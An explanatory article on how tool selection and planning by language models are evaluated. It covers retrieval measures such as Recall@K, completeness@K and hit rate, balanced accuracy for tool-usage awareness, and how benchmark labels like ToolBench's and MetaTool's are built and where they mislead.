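# Measuring how well language models choose tools and plan tasks: Recall@K, NDCG, plan accuracy and their limits

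## How language models use tools, and what gets scored

A large language model writes text from patterns it learned in training. By itself, it cannot look up this morning's gold price, book a room or correct a record in a database. Developers give it tools to do these things. Tools are external functions, such as web services and database queries, that the model can call while it works on a request. A model that works through a task by calling a tool, reading the result and continuing is usually called an agent.

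A model using tools can fail in several places. It may answer from memory when it should have looked something up. The right tool may not be among those it is given. It may call the right tool with the wrong input, or get back a correct figure and then make an arithmetic mistake. Researchers therefore measure different parts of the task separately, and most measures score how closely the model's output matches a correct answer written beforehand. This is fair when only one answer is correct, but tool use often allows several, and the main doubt about the scores is how much the comparison misses in those cases.

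### Tools, pools and retrievers

A language model receives a short written definition of each tool, which gives its name, a description of what it does, and its parameters, the inputs it needs. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, uses the example of get_weather, a tool that takes a location. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names get_weather and fills in "Paris" as the location. The developer's application runs the function and sends the output back to the model, which uses it to write an answer for the user. The model chooses among tools using only their definitions, so it can easily pass over a good tool with a vague description.

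Papers disagree on what counts as one tool. Some, such as *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), use the word for a bundle of functions from one provider. *ToolLLM* introduced ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use that has 3,451 tools by this definition, containing 16,464 APIs (application programming interfaces, here single functions that a program can call over the web). *Tool Learning with Large Language Models* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts each API as a tool, which gives ToolBench 16,464 tools. This second definition suits measurement better because a model calls one function at a time.

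The tool pool is the whole collection of tools from which a system must choose. Pools have grown quickly. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, monitored repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting tools to agents, and counted 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. No single agent has to choose from all of them, but even one company's pool can be too big to show to a model. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that the tool definitions at the payments firm PayPal total 140,200 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. They fill 70.1% of a 200,000-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) before the user types anything. Caching the definitions between requests saves some of the processing, but they still take up the same space in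 the window.

Besides taking up space, long lists of tools make models choose less well. According to *Tool search tool*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, Claude's choices start to get worse at 30 to 50 available tools. OpenAI advises developers to aim for fewer than 20 at the start of a turn, and calls this "just a soft suggestion". Neither number is a sharp threshold, and both will presumably change as models improve, but a pool of thousands of tools far exceeds them.

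Most systems with large pools of tools search them first. A component called the retriever ranks the pool for a given request and passes the top few tools to the model. Qu and colleagues sort retrievers into two families. Term-based retrievers, such as the widely used BM25, look for words that the request and the tool description share. Semantic retrievers use a neural network to turn both texts into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and rank the tools by how close their vectors are to the request's. The network is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A request for the price of "bullion" may share no useful word with the description of a tool that returns metal rates, so a term-based retriever will tend to miss that tool, while a semantic one has a chance of finding it. *HumanMCP* (2026) is a dataset of artificial requests, written in the manner of many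 different users, that covers 2,800 tools. In its tests with more than 2,000 tools, semantic retrieval did significantly better than keyword search, and better than putting all the tools into the model's context.

In some current products, the model writes the search itself. Claude can start with little more than a search tool. It writes a text pattern or a plain-language query and by default gets back the definitions of at most five matching tools, out of as many as 10,000 that the developer has held back. OpenAI offers a similar arrangement. The cut-off matters most for measurement, because the model can't use a tool ranked sixth unless it searches again or asks for a longer list. Retrieval measures therefore cover only the first K places of a ranking, which is what the "@K" in their names means.

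### Four stages, one example

In their survey, Qu and colleagues divide tool use into four stages: task planning, tool selection, tool calling and response generation. They illustrate each stage with a single request to GPT-4, for the value in Chinese yuan of 5 ounces of gold plus 1 million Amazon shares. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), who re-ran many tool-use benchmarks in *ToLeaP*, report that recent work divides the subject in roughly the same way.

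The first step is planning. GPT-4 was told to cover the request with as few sub-questions as possible, and it produced three: the price of gold per ounce in dollars, the price of one Amazon share in dollars, and the exchange rate between the dollar and the yuan. The model could not supply any of these from memory because all three change daily.

In the selection stage, the model matches tools to sub-questions. To find the gold price, GPT-4 chose a metal-price API over a source of news from the website Medium and a feed of cryptocurrency videos. The choice was easy because the list had no other metal-price tool.

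To call the tool, the model fills in its parameters. The metal-price API takes codes for a metal and a base currency, and GPT-4 supplied XAU, the code for gold, and USD. The documentation doesn't fix the base currency, so a call with the code for yuan would also have fit it, and would presumably have priced the gold in yuan directly.

The last step is response generation. In this example, GPT-4 worked from the tools' results, which were 1,919.76 dollars for an ounce of gold, 130 dollars for a share, and 7.24 yuan to the dollar. The survey prints GPT-4's answer as 941,269,495.87 yuan, but the figures shown give 941,269,495.33. The difference of about half a yuan is negligible, but a test that requires an exact match would fail this answer, even though the same run would get full marks on any test of tool selection.

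Scoring the early stages requires an answer key, which a simpler version of the example can illustrate. The request is for the total value in yuan of 5 ounces of gold and a holding of Amazon shares of any size. Three tools are enough: a metal-price tool M, a share-price tool S and an exchange-rate tool X. These form the reference set, the tools that a benchmark labels as correct for the request. (Papers usually call them "gold" or "ground-truth" tools, but "reference" avoids confusion with the metal.) The pool also contains X2, another provider's exchange-rate tool. X2 returns the same rate as X and would work equally well, but the benchmark does not label it as correct.

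A reference plan specifies more than a reference set. It is the one sequence or graph of tool calls that a benchmark labels as correct. In this example, it is M, then S, then X, followed by the arithmetic. The three lookups don't depend on each other, so any order would work, but a plan written as a sequence has to list them in one.

The survey assigns the measures to the stages as follows.

| Stage | Measure | What it checks |
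|---|---|---|
| Task planning | Tool-usage awareness | How accurately the model judges whether a request needs a tool at all |
| Task planning | Plan accuracy | How closely the model's plan matches the reference plan |
| Task planning | Pass rate | The share of tasks that count as completed |
| Tool selection | Recall@K | The share of the reference set among the first K tools, averaged over requests |
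| Tool selection | Completeness@K | The share of requests whose whole reference set is among the first K tools |
| Tool selection | NDCG@K | How high the relevant tools stand within the first K, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Tool calling | Parameter checks | Whether the call has all required inputs, in the format and range that the documentation sets |
| Response generation | Exact match, F1, BLEU, ROUGE-L | How far the final answer agrees with a reference answer, as a whole or in its words |

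Pass rate is an odd fit for the first group, where the survey places it as a test of whether a plan deals with the request. The evaluator has to look at a finished run to score it, and a run can fail for reasons unrelated to planning.

Tool selection often happens in two steps. A retriever cuts the pool to a shortlist, and then the language model picks from the shortlist. Recall@K, completeness@K and NDCG@K score a ranked list, so in a system with a retriever they measure how well the retriever worked, not how well the model then chose. Some benchmarks skip the retriever. In most of the experiments in *ToolLLM*, for instance, Qin and colleagues gave each model the labelled APIs directly. *ToolMenuBench* (2026), a benchmark of ways to build the shortlist, points out that tests of function calling often assume an already chosen set of candidates. A model that can handle a small set of distinct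 tools may behave differently when given a large registry full of near-duplicates.

The order of the stages is also idealised. Qu and colleagues distinguish agents that plan everything at the start from agents that plan a step, call a tool, read the result and revise. They used the first kind for their example because the second is awkward to show in stages. A newer survey, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), treats the loop of reasoning and acting as a standard pattern. An agent that works this way may never write down a complete plan, so an evaluator who wants to grade its plan has to reconstruct it from the trajectory, the full record of the agent's calls and their results. The survey also describes how benchmarks have moved from checking whether single calls are correct towards checking whether the whole task succeeds in an interactive environment.

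Chen and colleagues go further, arguing that the four abilities depend on one another and shouldn't be scored in isolation. For example, training a model on the calling format of one environment can damage its general grasp of language, yet a benchmark that scores only calls would record an improvement. The objection is sound, but a single score for the whole task can't show where a failed run went wrong. If an agent never delivers the yuan figure, its developer needs to know whether X was missing from the shortlist or the model was given X but didn't use it, because the two faults need different fixes.

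### Where the reference labels come from

Qin and colleagues built ToolBench by picking the APIs first and then having a language model write requests to fit them. They did not collect requests from users and then search the pool for every tool that could help.

They began with 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and removed those that did not work, responded slowly or returned junk, which left the 16,464. None of these tests checked for duplicates, and the marketplace could contain many. They note that APIs in the same RapidAPI collection (one of its 500-odd fine-grained groupings) often have similar functions or goals.

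To sample APIs for the simpler requests, the researchers went through the providers' bundles one at a time. For the harder ones, they drew two to five bundles at random from the same category or collection and took at most three APIs from each. They added this restriction because drawing from the whole pool tended to produce sets of tools that no natural request would combine.

ChatGPT then received the documentation of the sampled APIs, three example requests written by human experts, and an instruction to write ten varied requests using those APIs. For each request, it also had to list the relevant APIs, which, according to the prompt, "have to strictly come from the provided API names". The prompt also called for as little overlap as possible between the APIs listed for different requests, which encourages variety but makes the lists less likely to be complete.

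The labels then went through one filter, which removed any request for which ChatGPT had named an API outside the sample. The filter was meant to catch invented APIs, but as described it would also have removed a request whose label included a real and useful API from elsewhere in the pool. Nearly 200,000 pairs of a request and its relevant APIs remained. The paper reports a human evaluation of how diverse the requests were, but no search for other APIs that could have served them.

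Such a label records which tools the request was written from, as the gold-and-shares request shows. Suppose the draw from the finance category yields M, S and X. ChatGPT is given the three definitions, writes a request about gold, Amazon shares and yuan, and lists M, S and X as relevant. It could not have listed X2, which was not in the draw. If the draw had contained X2 instead of X, ChatGPT could have written exactly the same request, with X2 labelled as correct and X left unlabelled. The label is therefore good evidence that M, S and X are relevant, but no evidence that X2 is irrelevant.

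Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, describe ToolBench's procedure of choosing tools first and then writing requests for them as the standard way to build retrieval benchmarks. When they looked for substitute tools in one such benchmark, they found at least one for 67.9% of the single-tool sub-requests.

Qin and colleagues were more cautious about scoring plans against a single recorded answer. They had ChatGPT search for a working chain of calls for each request, using only the sampled APIs and a search method that could stop once it found one. This produced 126,486 requests with solution paths, which they used to train their own model. They did not use such paths to score the test, arguing that a request may have an unlimited number of valid solutions and that the APIs change over time. ToolBench therefore reports a pass rate, while other benchmarks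 score models against a fixed reference plan.

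## Tool-usage awareness: does the model know when it needs a tool?

Evaluators measure tool-usage awareness as a yes-or-no classification. Each request is labeled as needing a tool or not, and the evaluator compares that label with the model's decision whether to use one.

A model's decision about whether to call a tool has four possible outcomes. Suppose a user asks for today's gold price. A model that calls the metal-price tool makes a needed call, and a model that quotes a price from its training data misses one. If the user asks for the chemical symbol for gold instead, a model that searches the web makes an unneeded call, and a model that just answers "Au" is right not to use a tool. A missed call often leads to a wrong or stale answer, while an unneeded call wastes time and money and occasionally spoils an answer that would have been right.

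### Why plain accuracy misleads

Plain accuracy is the share of requests on which the model's choice matches the label. It depends heavily on the mix of requests. In an invented test of 100 requests, 90 need a tool. Model A calls a tool every time. Model B judges each request and gets 80% of each kind right.

| | Right on the 90 that need a tool | Right on the 10 that don't | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
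|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (always calls) | 90 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Model B (judges each request) | 72 | 8 | 80% | 80% |

Model A wins on plain accuracy without making a single judgement. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by working out the share of right choices within each group and averaging the two shares. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting While Learning*, a paper on training models to use scientific tools selectively, define it as

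tool usage accuracy = ½ × ( EN / (EN + ET) + HT / (HN + HT) )

E stands for an easy question, which the model can answer without tools, and H stands for a hard one. T means the model used a tool and N means it did not, so EN is the number of easy questions it answered directly. For Model A, the formula gives ½ × (0/10 + 90/90), or 50%. A model that never calls a tool also gets 50%, and a model that decides by coin toss averages 50%.

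By this measure, the well-known models of 2024 scored at about chance. Across six scientific datasets, Lyu and colleagues report averages of 49.3% for GPT-4o and 51.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A small model they trained for the purpose reached 63.9%.

The correction can reverse a ranking in real data too. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave small open models a calculator and 4,000 arithmetic problems. Qwen3-4B correctly chose whether to use the calculator on 73.5% of the problems, and the larger Qwen3-8B on only 58.4%. Qwen3-4B's plain accuracy was high because it rarely used the calculator and most of the problems didn't require it, but it missed 70% of the calls it needed. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published counts, puts Qwen3-8B ahead by 65.6% to 57.6%.

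### MetaTool's yes-or-no test

Much of the later work builds on or disputes *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Huang, Shi and colleagues collected descriptions of 390 ChatGPT plugins, merged and split them into 195 tools so that no two would do the same job, and had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write requests for the tools. Their awareness test has 515 requests that need a tool and 515 that don't, taken from public collections of instructions and common-sense questions. The total is therefore 1,030, but *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reused the test, reports 1,040.

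The model receives only the request and a prompt that explains why a model might need tools. It answers yes or no to whether it needs a tool, with no list of tools to choose from and without calling any.

Since half the requests need a tool, guessing scores about 50%. ChatGPT scored 74.9%, and the other seven models scored between 51.9% and 65.1%. Among the weakest, Llama2-13b identified only 6% of the requests that needed a tool, while Llama2-7b identified 85% by answering yes to nearly everything. Adding five worked examples to the prompt could switch a model from answering no too often to answering yes too often. With the examples, Vicuna-13b identified 97% of the requests that needed a tool, up from 28%, but its accuracy fell from 61% to 55%.

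Huang and colleagues also report F1, a common score that combines the share of needed calls the model identifies with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. F1 is a poor choice here because it gives no credit for correct "no" answers. If half the requests in a test need a tool, answering yes to all of them gives an F1 of 67%. Without worked examples, Llama2-7b scored higher than Vicuna-33b on F1 (65% to 53%) but 11 points lower on accuracy.

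Scores also depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4-turbo scored 84.4% when Li and colleagues gave it five examples and an explanation of when models need tools, and 61.3% when they didn't. The gap suggests that the test partly measures whether a model has been told what the benchmark's designers mean by "need".

A model's answers in such a test may also differ from its behavior. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked seven models whether they needed help with a request, and separately recorded whether they called a tool for it. The open model GPT-OSS-120B mostly called a tool when it had reported needing help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes called a search tool after reporting that it needed no help, and the small Llama3.2-3B's answers were largely unrelated to its tool calls. A yes-or-no questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave.

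### Watching what models do

In *WTU-EVAL*, Ning, Su and colleagues (2024) let models choose whether to use real tools. They labelled each of eleven existing datasets as a whole: six, covering translation, mathematics and search, as needing tools, and five, covering reading comprehension, common sense and similar skills, as not needing them. Each model answered the questions once without tools and once with tools available.

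Labels this coarse are often wrong. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is labelled as needing a calculator, but ChatGPT solved 67% of the problems without one, so it did not need the tool for at least those problems. When it had the option of using a calculator, it solved only 58%.

On BoolQ, one of the other five datasets, which consists of yes-or-no reading questions, ChatGPT's score fell from 89% to 6% once tools were available. Ning and colleagues blame frequent misuse of tools and models' difficulty with the complicated instructions that came with them. ChatGPT's score recovered to 76% when the prompt included worked examples, so much of the fall probably reflects confusion about the format rather than bad judgement about tools.

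In other benchmarks, awareness is one part of a larger test. UltraTool, introduced in *Planning, Creation, Usage* (2024), scores models on six abilities that span planning, creating new tools and using existing ones. Its requests come from complex real-world cases. Li and colleagues' benchmark, MeCa, has 7,000 queries in six tasks. The simplest task offers no tools, as in MetaTool. Another offers one tool, which may be irrelevant, and a third offers two to five. The other three repeat these set-ups in longer conversations.

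MeCa shows that a model's score on one awareness test is a poor predictor of its score on another. The explanatory prompt improved every model's score on MetaTool but lowered the scores of both models tested on MeCa's single-turn tasks with tools provided. With a single tool, one model dropped from 80.3% to 62.3% and the other from 55.7% to 42.3%. Perhaps a list of good reasons to use tools makes a model more likely to answer yes, even when the available tool is useless.

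### Three questions in one

These tests often merge three questions about need: whether the request calls for any tool, whether a suitable tool is available, and whether this particular model needs the help.

The gold-and-shares request shows how the answers can differ. Any model needs a tool to get today's exchange rate. But if the developer has supplied only the metal-price and share-price tools, no call will fetch the rate, and the model should respond that it can't get it. Once the prices and the rate are in the conversation, only arithmetic remains, and whether that needs a tool depends on how reliably the model does arithmetic.

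MetaTool's awareness test measures only whether a model knows that it needs some tool. Huang and colleagues separately tested whether models notice that no suitable tool is available, in what they call the reliability subtask. For each of 975 requests, they removed the correct tool and the tools most similar to it, then offered the model a random selection of the rest, so the right answer was "none". ChatGPT gave that answer 50% of the time, or 78% with five worked examples. No other model got above 7% without examples, while people scored 96%. The models chose unrelated tools and sometimes invented new ones.

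Every request in that subtask needs a tool, but the correct behaviour is to call none. Pooling it with the awareness test would count the same choice as an error in one test and a success in the other. The subtask remains in use, for example in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025). The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, has a similar category in which none of the available functions fits the request.

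A relevant tool can fail to help, or even make answers worse. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B to describe 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs. Without search, 350 of its answers fell short of their standard for factual accuracy. Searching the web improved only 44% of those answers, and it worsened 32% of the 150 that were already good. Llama3.2-3B needed help with arithmetic on a set of word problems with large numbers, but it couldn't use a calculator effectively. It solved 2% of the problems when it called the calculator on nearly every one, and 14% when the researchers capped its calls at a fifth of the problems.

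### Hard cases for a fixed label

Most awareness tests give each request one label for all models. This works when a request clearly needs a tool, such as asking for an unpublished exchange rate, or clearly doesn't, such as asking for a joke about cats, but it works much less well for requests in between.

Arithmetic tasks are hard to label as needing a tool or not. Huang and colleagues dropped simple sums from their tool requests but kept complex calculations, because models of the time did complex calculations badly. Such labels quickly go out of date as models improve. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark with easy, medium and hard tasks. One of its examples of a hard task is deciding whether 104,729 is prime, but a model may simply remember the answer, because this number is the 10,000th prime and appears in many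 published lists.

Facts that may have changed also make it hard to judge whether a model needs a tool. In the part of MeCa that deals with search, Li and colleagues labelled questions about recent news as needing a search and questions about stable facts, such as the Earth's orbit around the Sun, as not needing one. The label on a news question may no longer be right for a model trained on that news. Facts such as who runs a company fall between these extremes. A model may give the right name from memory and still have had good reason to search, because it can't tell from memory alone whether the person has since left. If the answer key is as old as the model's training data, the evaluator may count an outdated name as correct and conclude that no search was necessary.

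Some requests lack a detail that the tool requires. Suppose a user asks for the value in yuan of 5 ounces of gold and "my Amazon shares" without saying how many shares. The request needs tools, and suitable ones are available, but none can supply the number of shares. A sensible model might ask the user first, or look up the prices and then ask. A test that scores only the first response would count asking first as a missed tool call. The label therefore needs to allow "ask" as well as "yes" and "no".

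### Labels relative to the model

Some models can handle a request alone that others can't, so no single label for that request can be right for every model. Huang and colleagues therefore kept a borderline request only if all their models solved it well or none could solve it. This made the comparison fairer, but it removed the cases in which a model has to judge its own ability. They also conceded that better models might make some of the tools unnecessary.

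Cheng and colleagues labeled the questions separately for each model. They had the model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted the question as needing a tool unless all ten answers were right. On the same 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for 14% and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%. A single set of labels for both would therefore have been wrong for one model or the other on a large share of the problems.

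The four models, judged against their own labels, made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and on 30.8% to 41.8% of a set of factual questions. The same model could err in different directions on the two sets. Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often, but its more common error on the factual questions was to skip a search it needed.

Sun and colleagues found that six open models strongly favoured calling tools. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. Telling the models that calls were expensive reduced the number of calls but did little to improve their choices about when to call. On hard tasks, it saved about one call in every three tasks, and accuracy fell by 11 points on average.

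Both teams also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the model would need a tool. Given one request that needed a tool and one that didn't, Sun and colleagues' probes ranked the two correctly 89% to 96% of the time. When Cheng and colleagues forced Qwen3-8B to follow its probe's predictions, wrong choices fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on the factual questions.

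Both papers conclude that models know when they need tools but fail to act on it, though "know" may be too strong. The probe is trained on labels that the model never sees, so its success shows that the activations contain useful information, which could be as simple as the length of the numbers in a sum. Cheng and colleagues note that difficulty is much easier to see from the text of an arithmetic problem than from a factual question, which fits the weaker result on factual questions. Still, developers can get better decisions out of these models without teaching them anything new about the world.

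The main objection to relative labels is that they make models hard to compare, because each model's questions are divided differently into "needed" and "unneeded". Balanced accuracy adjusts for how many questions fall into each group, but not for which ones. A strong model's "needed" group contains only the questions it gets wrong without a tool, and these may be easier or harder to recognise than the ordinary sums that a weak model gets wrong. A model's score can even fall because the model has improved. If it always uses a calculator for three-digit multiplication and then learns to do the sums unaided, its behaviour hasn't changed, but those calls now all count as unneeded.

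The labels also depend on how strict the evaluator is. If the rule requires ten correct answers out of ten, a question that a model gets right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of being labelled as needing a tool (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With a single trial, the chance would be 5%. When Lyu and colleagues increased the number of sampled answers used to set their labels from one to five, their untrained model's score on a mathematics dataset rose from 50% to 62%.

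Fixed labels are therefore still better for ranking models, as long as every model needs a tool for the same requests. Sun and colleagues ensure this for some of their hard tasks by asking about invented people and events, which no model can have learned about. Relative labels are more useful to a developer who wants to know where one model goes wrong.

Researchers can also compare models without labelling when a tool is needed. Wu and colleagues scored each model on the same 500 entities under three policies: never search, always search, and search when the model chooses to. Mistral-Small-3.1 never chose to search and scored 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.83 when it always searched. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.72 when it chose for itself and 0.76 when it always searched. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 both when it chose for itself and when it never searched, and 0.86 when it always searched.

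Picking the better policy for each entity in hindsight would have raised GPT-5.5's score to 0.94. That figure overstates what good judgement could achieve, because the model's answers vary from run to run and choosing in hindsight also picks out the lucky ones. The comparison with the two fixed policies doesn't have this problem. It shows that GPT-5.5 avoided two-thirds of the searches with almost no loss of accuracy, but would have done equally well on this task, on average, by never searching.

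## Recall@K and completeness: were all the needed tools found?

For each query, recall@K is the share of the labelled tools that appear in the retriever's top K results. Completeness@K is 1 if all of them appear and 0 otherwise.

### Partial credit or none

Call the reference set R and the first K tools in the ranking L. Vertical bars stand for the number of tools in a set, and L ∩ R for the tools that are in both. For one request,

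recall@K = |L ∩ R| / |R|

completeness@K = 1 if L contains every tool in R, otherwise 0

A benchmark reports the average of each over all its requests.

In the gold-and-shares example, R consists of the metal-price tool M, the share-price tool S and the exchange-rate tool X. Suppose the retriever returns M, a news feed, S, the other exchange-rate tool X2 and a calendar, in that order. The list has two of the three labelled tools, so Recall@5 is 2/3. Completeness@5 is 0 because X is missing. X2 does not count towards either score because it is unlabelled.

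Qu, Dai and colleagues, who also wrote the survey, introduced completeness as COMP@K in *Towards Completeness-Oriented Tool Retrieval for Large Language Models* (2024). They argued for it with the same request about gold, Amazon shares and yuan. A retriever that scores each tool separately may return several share-price tools and no exchange-rate tool, so the model can't give the total. Zhang, Fan and colleagues proposed the same measure in *Data-Efficient Massive Tool Retrieval* (2024), calling it Sufficiency@K. Their definition gives a score of 1 when the retrieved tools are adequate for the task. This could be read as letting X2 stand in for X, but their benchmark has a fixed list of correct tools for each request.

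The case for all-or-nothing scoring is clearest when one tool needs another's output. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to find an issue in Linear, a project-tracking service, and then edit it. If the shortlist has only the edit tool, recall is 50%, but the agent can't find the issue and the task fails. Such chains are common. In the toolkits of Arcade, where Partee and colleagues work, 504 of 1,181 tools need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

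When a request takes two steps, users seldom mention the first. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user watching *The Last of Us* asks for similar shows. This requires one tool to look up the show's ID and another to get recommendations for that ID. The retriever's top five tools did not include both until a language model rewrote the request to spell out the two steps.

Completeness is all-or-nothing and measures only one shortlist, so it can understate the performance of a system that can recover from a missing tool. An agent might search again, or give the total in dollars and explain that it couldn't convert it.

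Two retrievers with the same recall can differ greatly in completeness. Suppose a test has 30 requests that need three tools each. Retriever A finds two of the three tools every time, while Retriever B finds all three for 20 requests and none for the other 10. Both have a recall of 67%, but completeness is 0% for A and 67% for B.

Real retrievers fall between these extremes. Qu and colleagues built ToolLens, a dataset of 18,770 requests that each need one to three tools, and trained a semantic retriever called Contriever on it. Contriever's Recall@3 was 83.6%, but its completeness@3 was only 59.5%. They then added COLT, a training method whose second stage learns which tools occur together in reference sets. Recall rose by 10 points, to 93.6%, and completeness by 25 points, to 84.6%. Completeness rose more because many of the lists had been missing only one tool.

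### Hit rate and precision

Hit rate@K is the share of requests with at least one labelled tool in the first K. Precision@K is the share of the first K tools that are labelled. For the list M, news, S, X2, calendar, the hit rate is 1 and precision is 2/5. These measures are easy to mix up. In their survey, Qu and colleagues describe Recall@K as the proportion of the selected tools that are in the reference set, which is precision, but their formula correctly divides by the size of the reference set.

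For any request, completeness can't be higher than recall, and recall can't be higher than the hit rate. When a request needs only one tool, all three are equal, because the retriever either finds the tool or misses it. Precision@5, however, can't exceed 1/5 when only one tool is labelled.

A high hit rate is therefore weak evidence that a retriever found all the tools for requests that need several. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a semantic retriever on 140 requests and 121 tools from five MCP servers. At K = 3, the hit rate was 97.1% and recall was 59.6%. The paper doesn't report completeness, but it can't have been above 59.6%. The precision and recall figures imply that a typical request had about three relevant tools, so the 97.1% mostly shows that the retriever found at least one of them.

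Mudunuri and colleagues report a precision of 92.1% and a hit rate of 85.0% at K = 1. By their definitions, these should be equal, because the list has only one tool and it is either relevant or not. They must have calculated at least one of the two by a different rule from the one they state.

### Choosing K

Recall, completeness and hit rate can't fall as K grows, because a longer list still contains everything in the shorter one. A system that shows the model its whole pool gets a perfect score on all three. A small K limits recall and completeness. With K = 2, the best possible recall for the gold-and-shares request is 2/3, and completeness is always 0.

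*The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a retriever with random selection. In one of its examples, an agent has 58 tools, four of which are relevant to the task. A random list of these tools would score as follows, on average.

| Tools shown (K) | Hit rate | Recall | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 9% | Under 0.01% |
| 20 | 83% | 34% | 1% |
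| 40 | 99% | 69% | 22% |
| 58 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When K is large relative to the pool, even a perfect retriever can hardly beat chance on hit rate, the score they concentrate on. Their conclusion applies much less to completeness. A random list of 40 tools nearly always includes at least one of the four relevant tools, but includes all four only about a fifth of the time.

None of these three scores goes down when the retriever adds useless tools, even though those tools may make the model do worse. Repantis and colleagues tested this with newsgroup posts instead of tools. When they raised K from 10 to 100, the hit rate rose from about 95% to 100%. But the accuracy of a language model that used the retrieved posts to classify messages fell from 66% to 50% with one retriever and from 68% to 58% with another. They used only 50 questions per setting, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain.

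The most informative K is the number of tools the model will see, but researchers don't always report results at that K. Partee and colleagues score their ranking at K = 10, whereas their product returns five tools for each task the agent describes, though an agent can describe several tasks at once.

In some analyses, Qu and colleagues set K for each request to the size of its reference set. Recall and precision are then equal, and a single wrong tool makes the list incomplete. With Contriever and COLT on ToolLens, recall under this rule was 92.8% and completeness was 83.0%. The rule removes the ceiling on scores and the reward for long lists, but in actual use the number of tools a request needs isn't known in advance.

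### One average for different kinds of request

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolRet, a public benchmark assembled from more than 30 existing datasets. The released data have 7,961 requests and 44,453 tools. Partee and colleagues point out that these counts differ from the paper's, and that requests average 1.77 labelled tools rather than the 2.17 the paper reports.

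The values behind that average vary widely. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) sorted the requests by how many tools they need. Only one tool is needed in 4,402 of the 7,961 requests (55%), so for most of the benchmark completeness is the same as the hit rate. Zhang ran five retrievers on all the requests, searching only the tools from each request's original dataset. The table shows their completeness at K = 10.

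| Retriever | 1 tool | 2 tools | 3 tools | 4 or more | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base | 67.2% | 42.6% | 16.9% | 12.9% | 50.7% |
| e5-base | 63.5% | 40.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 48.1% |
| COLT, first stage only | 64.2% | 52.5% | 23.4% | 12.9% | 52.3% |
| Decomposition | 66.4% | 45.0% | 23.3% | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Graph-of-Skills | 58.3% | 25.5% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 40.2% |

The first two are general-purpose semantic retrievers. Decomposition uses a language model to split the request into parts, and bge-base then searches for tools that match each part. Graph-of-Skills links tools when one produces what another needs, and uses the links in its ranking.

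When a request needed several tools, the retrievers often found some of them but seldom all. Completeness was between 58% and 67% on requests that needed one tool and fell to between 8% and 17% on those that needed four or more. Recall fell less. Across all requests that needed at least two tools, it was between 41% and 61%, depending on the retriever.

Some of this fall is expected because needing more tools gives the retriever more chances to miss one. If bge-base had a 67.2% chance of finding each tool, independently of the others, it would find both of two tools 45% of the time, all of three 30% and all of four 20%. Its actual score is close to this for two tools but much lower for three and for four or more. The individual tools were also harder to find, with bge-base's recall falling from 67% on one-tool requests to about 46% on those that need three or more.

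The number of tools may not be the only difference between these groups, because requests that need many tools may come from different datasets, with harder wording or more similar tools. The same doubt applies to an earlier result from Zhang and colleagues. With an off-the-shelf retriever, Sufficiency@5 was 81% on a subset whose requests all need one tool, 24% on one whose requests need two or three, and 16% on one whose requests need one to four. The last subset has the smallest pool, 54 tools, so pool size doesn't explain its low score. But its tools all serve a film database and have finely divided functions, which makes the right ones hard to pick out.

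The best retriever also changed with the number of tools a request needed. On one-tool requests, bge-base beat COLT by 3 points, but COLT was ahead by 10 on two-tool requests, and decomposition did best on requests for four or more tools. Across all multi-tool requests, COLT led bge-base by 7.4 points. With these gaps, a single average would rank bge-base above COLT only if fewer than about 29% of the requests needed several tools. The ranking would therefore depend on the benchmark's mix of requests, which may be very different from the mix a particular agent receives.

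This happened when Zhang repeated the analysis without the requests derived from ToolBench, the source of COLT's training data. COLT still had higher completeness on multi-tool requests, at 34.7% against 31.7% for bge-base, but bge-base was ahead on average across the whole remaining set, at 55.7% against 54.5%. A developer who used that average to choose a retriever for multi-step work would have picked the worse one. Reporting scores separately for each number of tools avoids this problem.

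### What it costs to find the whole set

Zhang then compared ways of organising the search on two benchmarks where nearly every request needs several tools. One of them, AppWorld, simulates everyday apps. The test uses 345 requests and a pool of 456 APIs. Each request needs between 2 and 12 APIs, with a median of six, including those that supply inputs for others.

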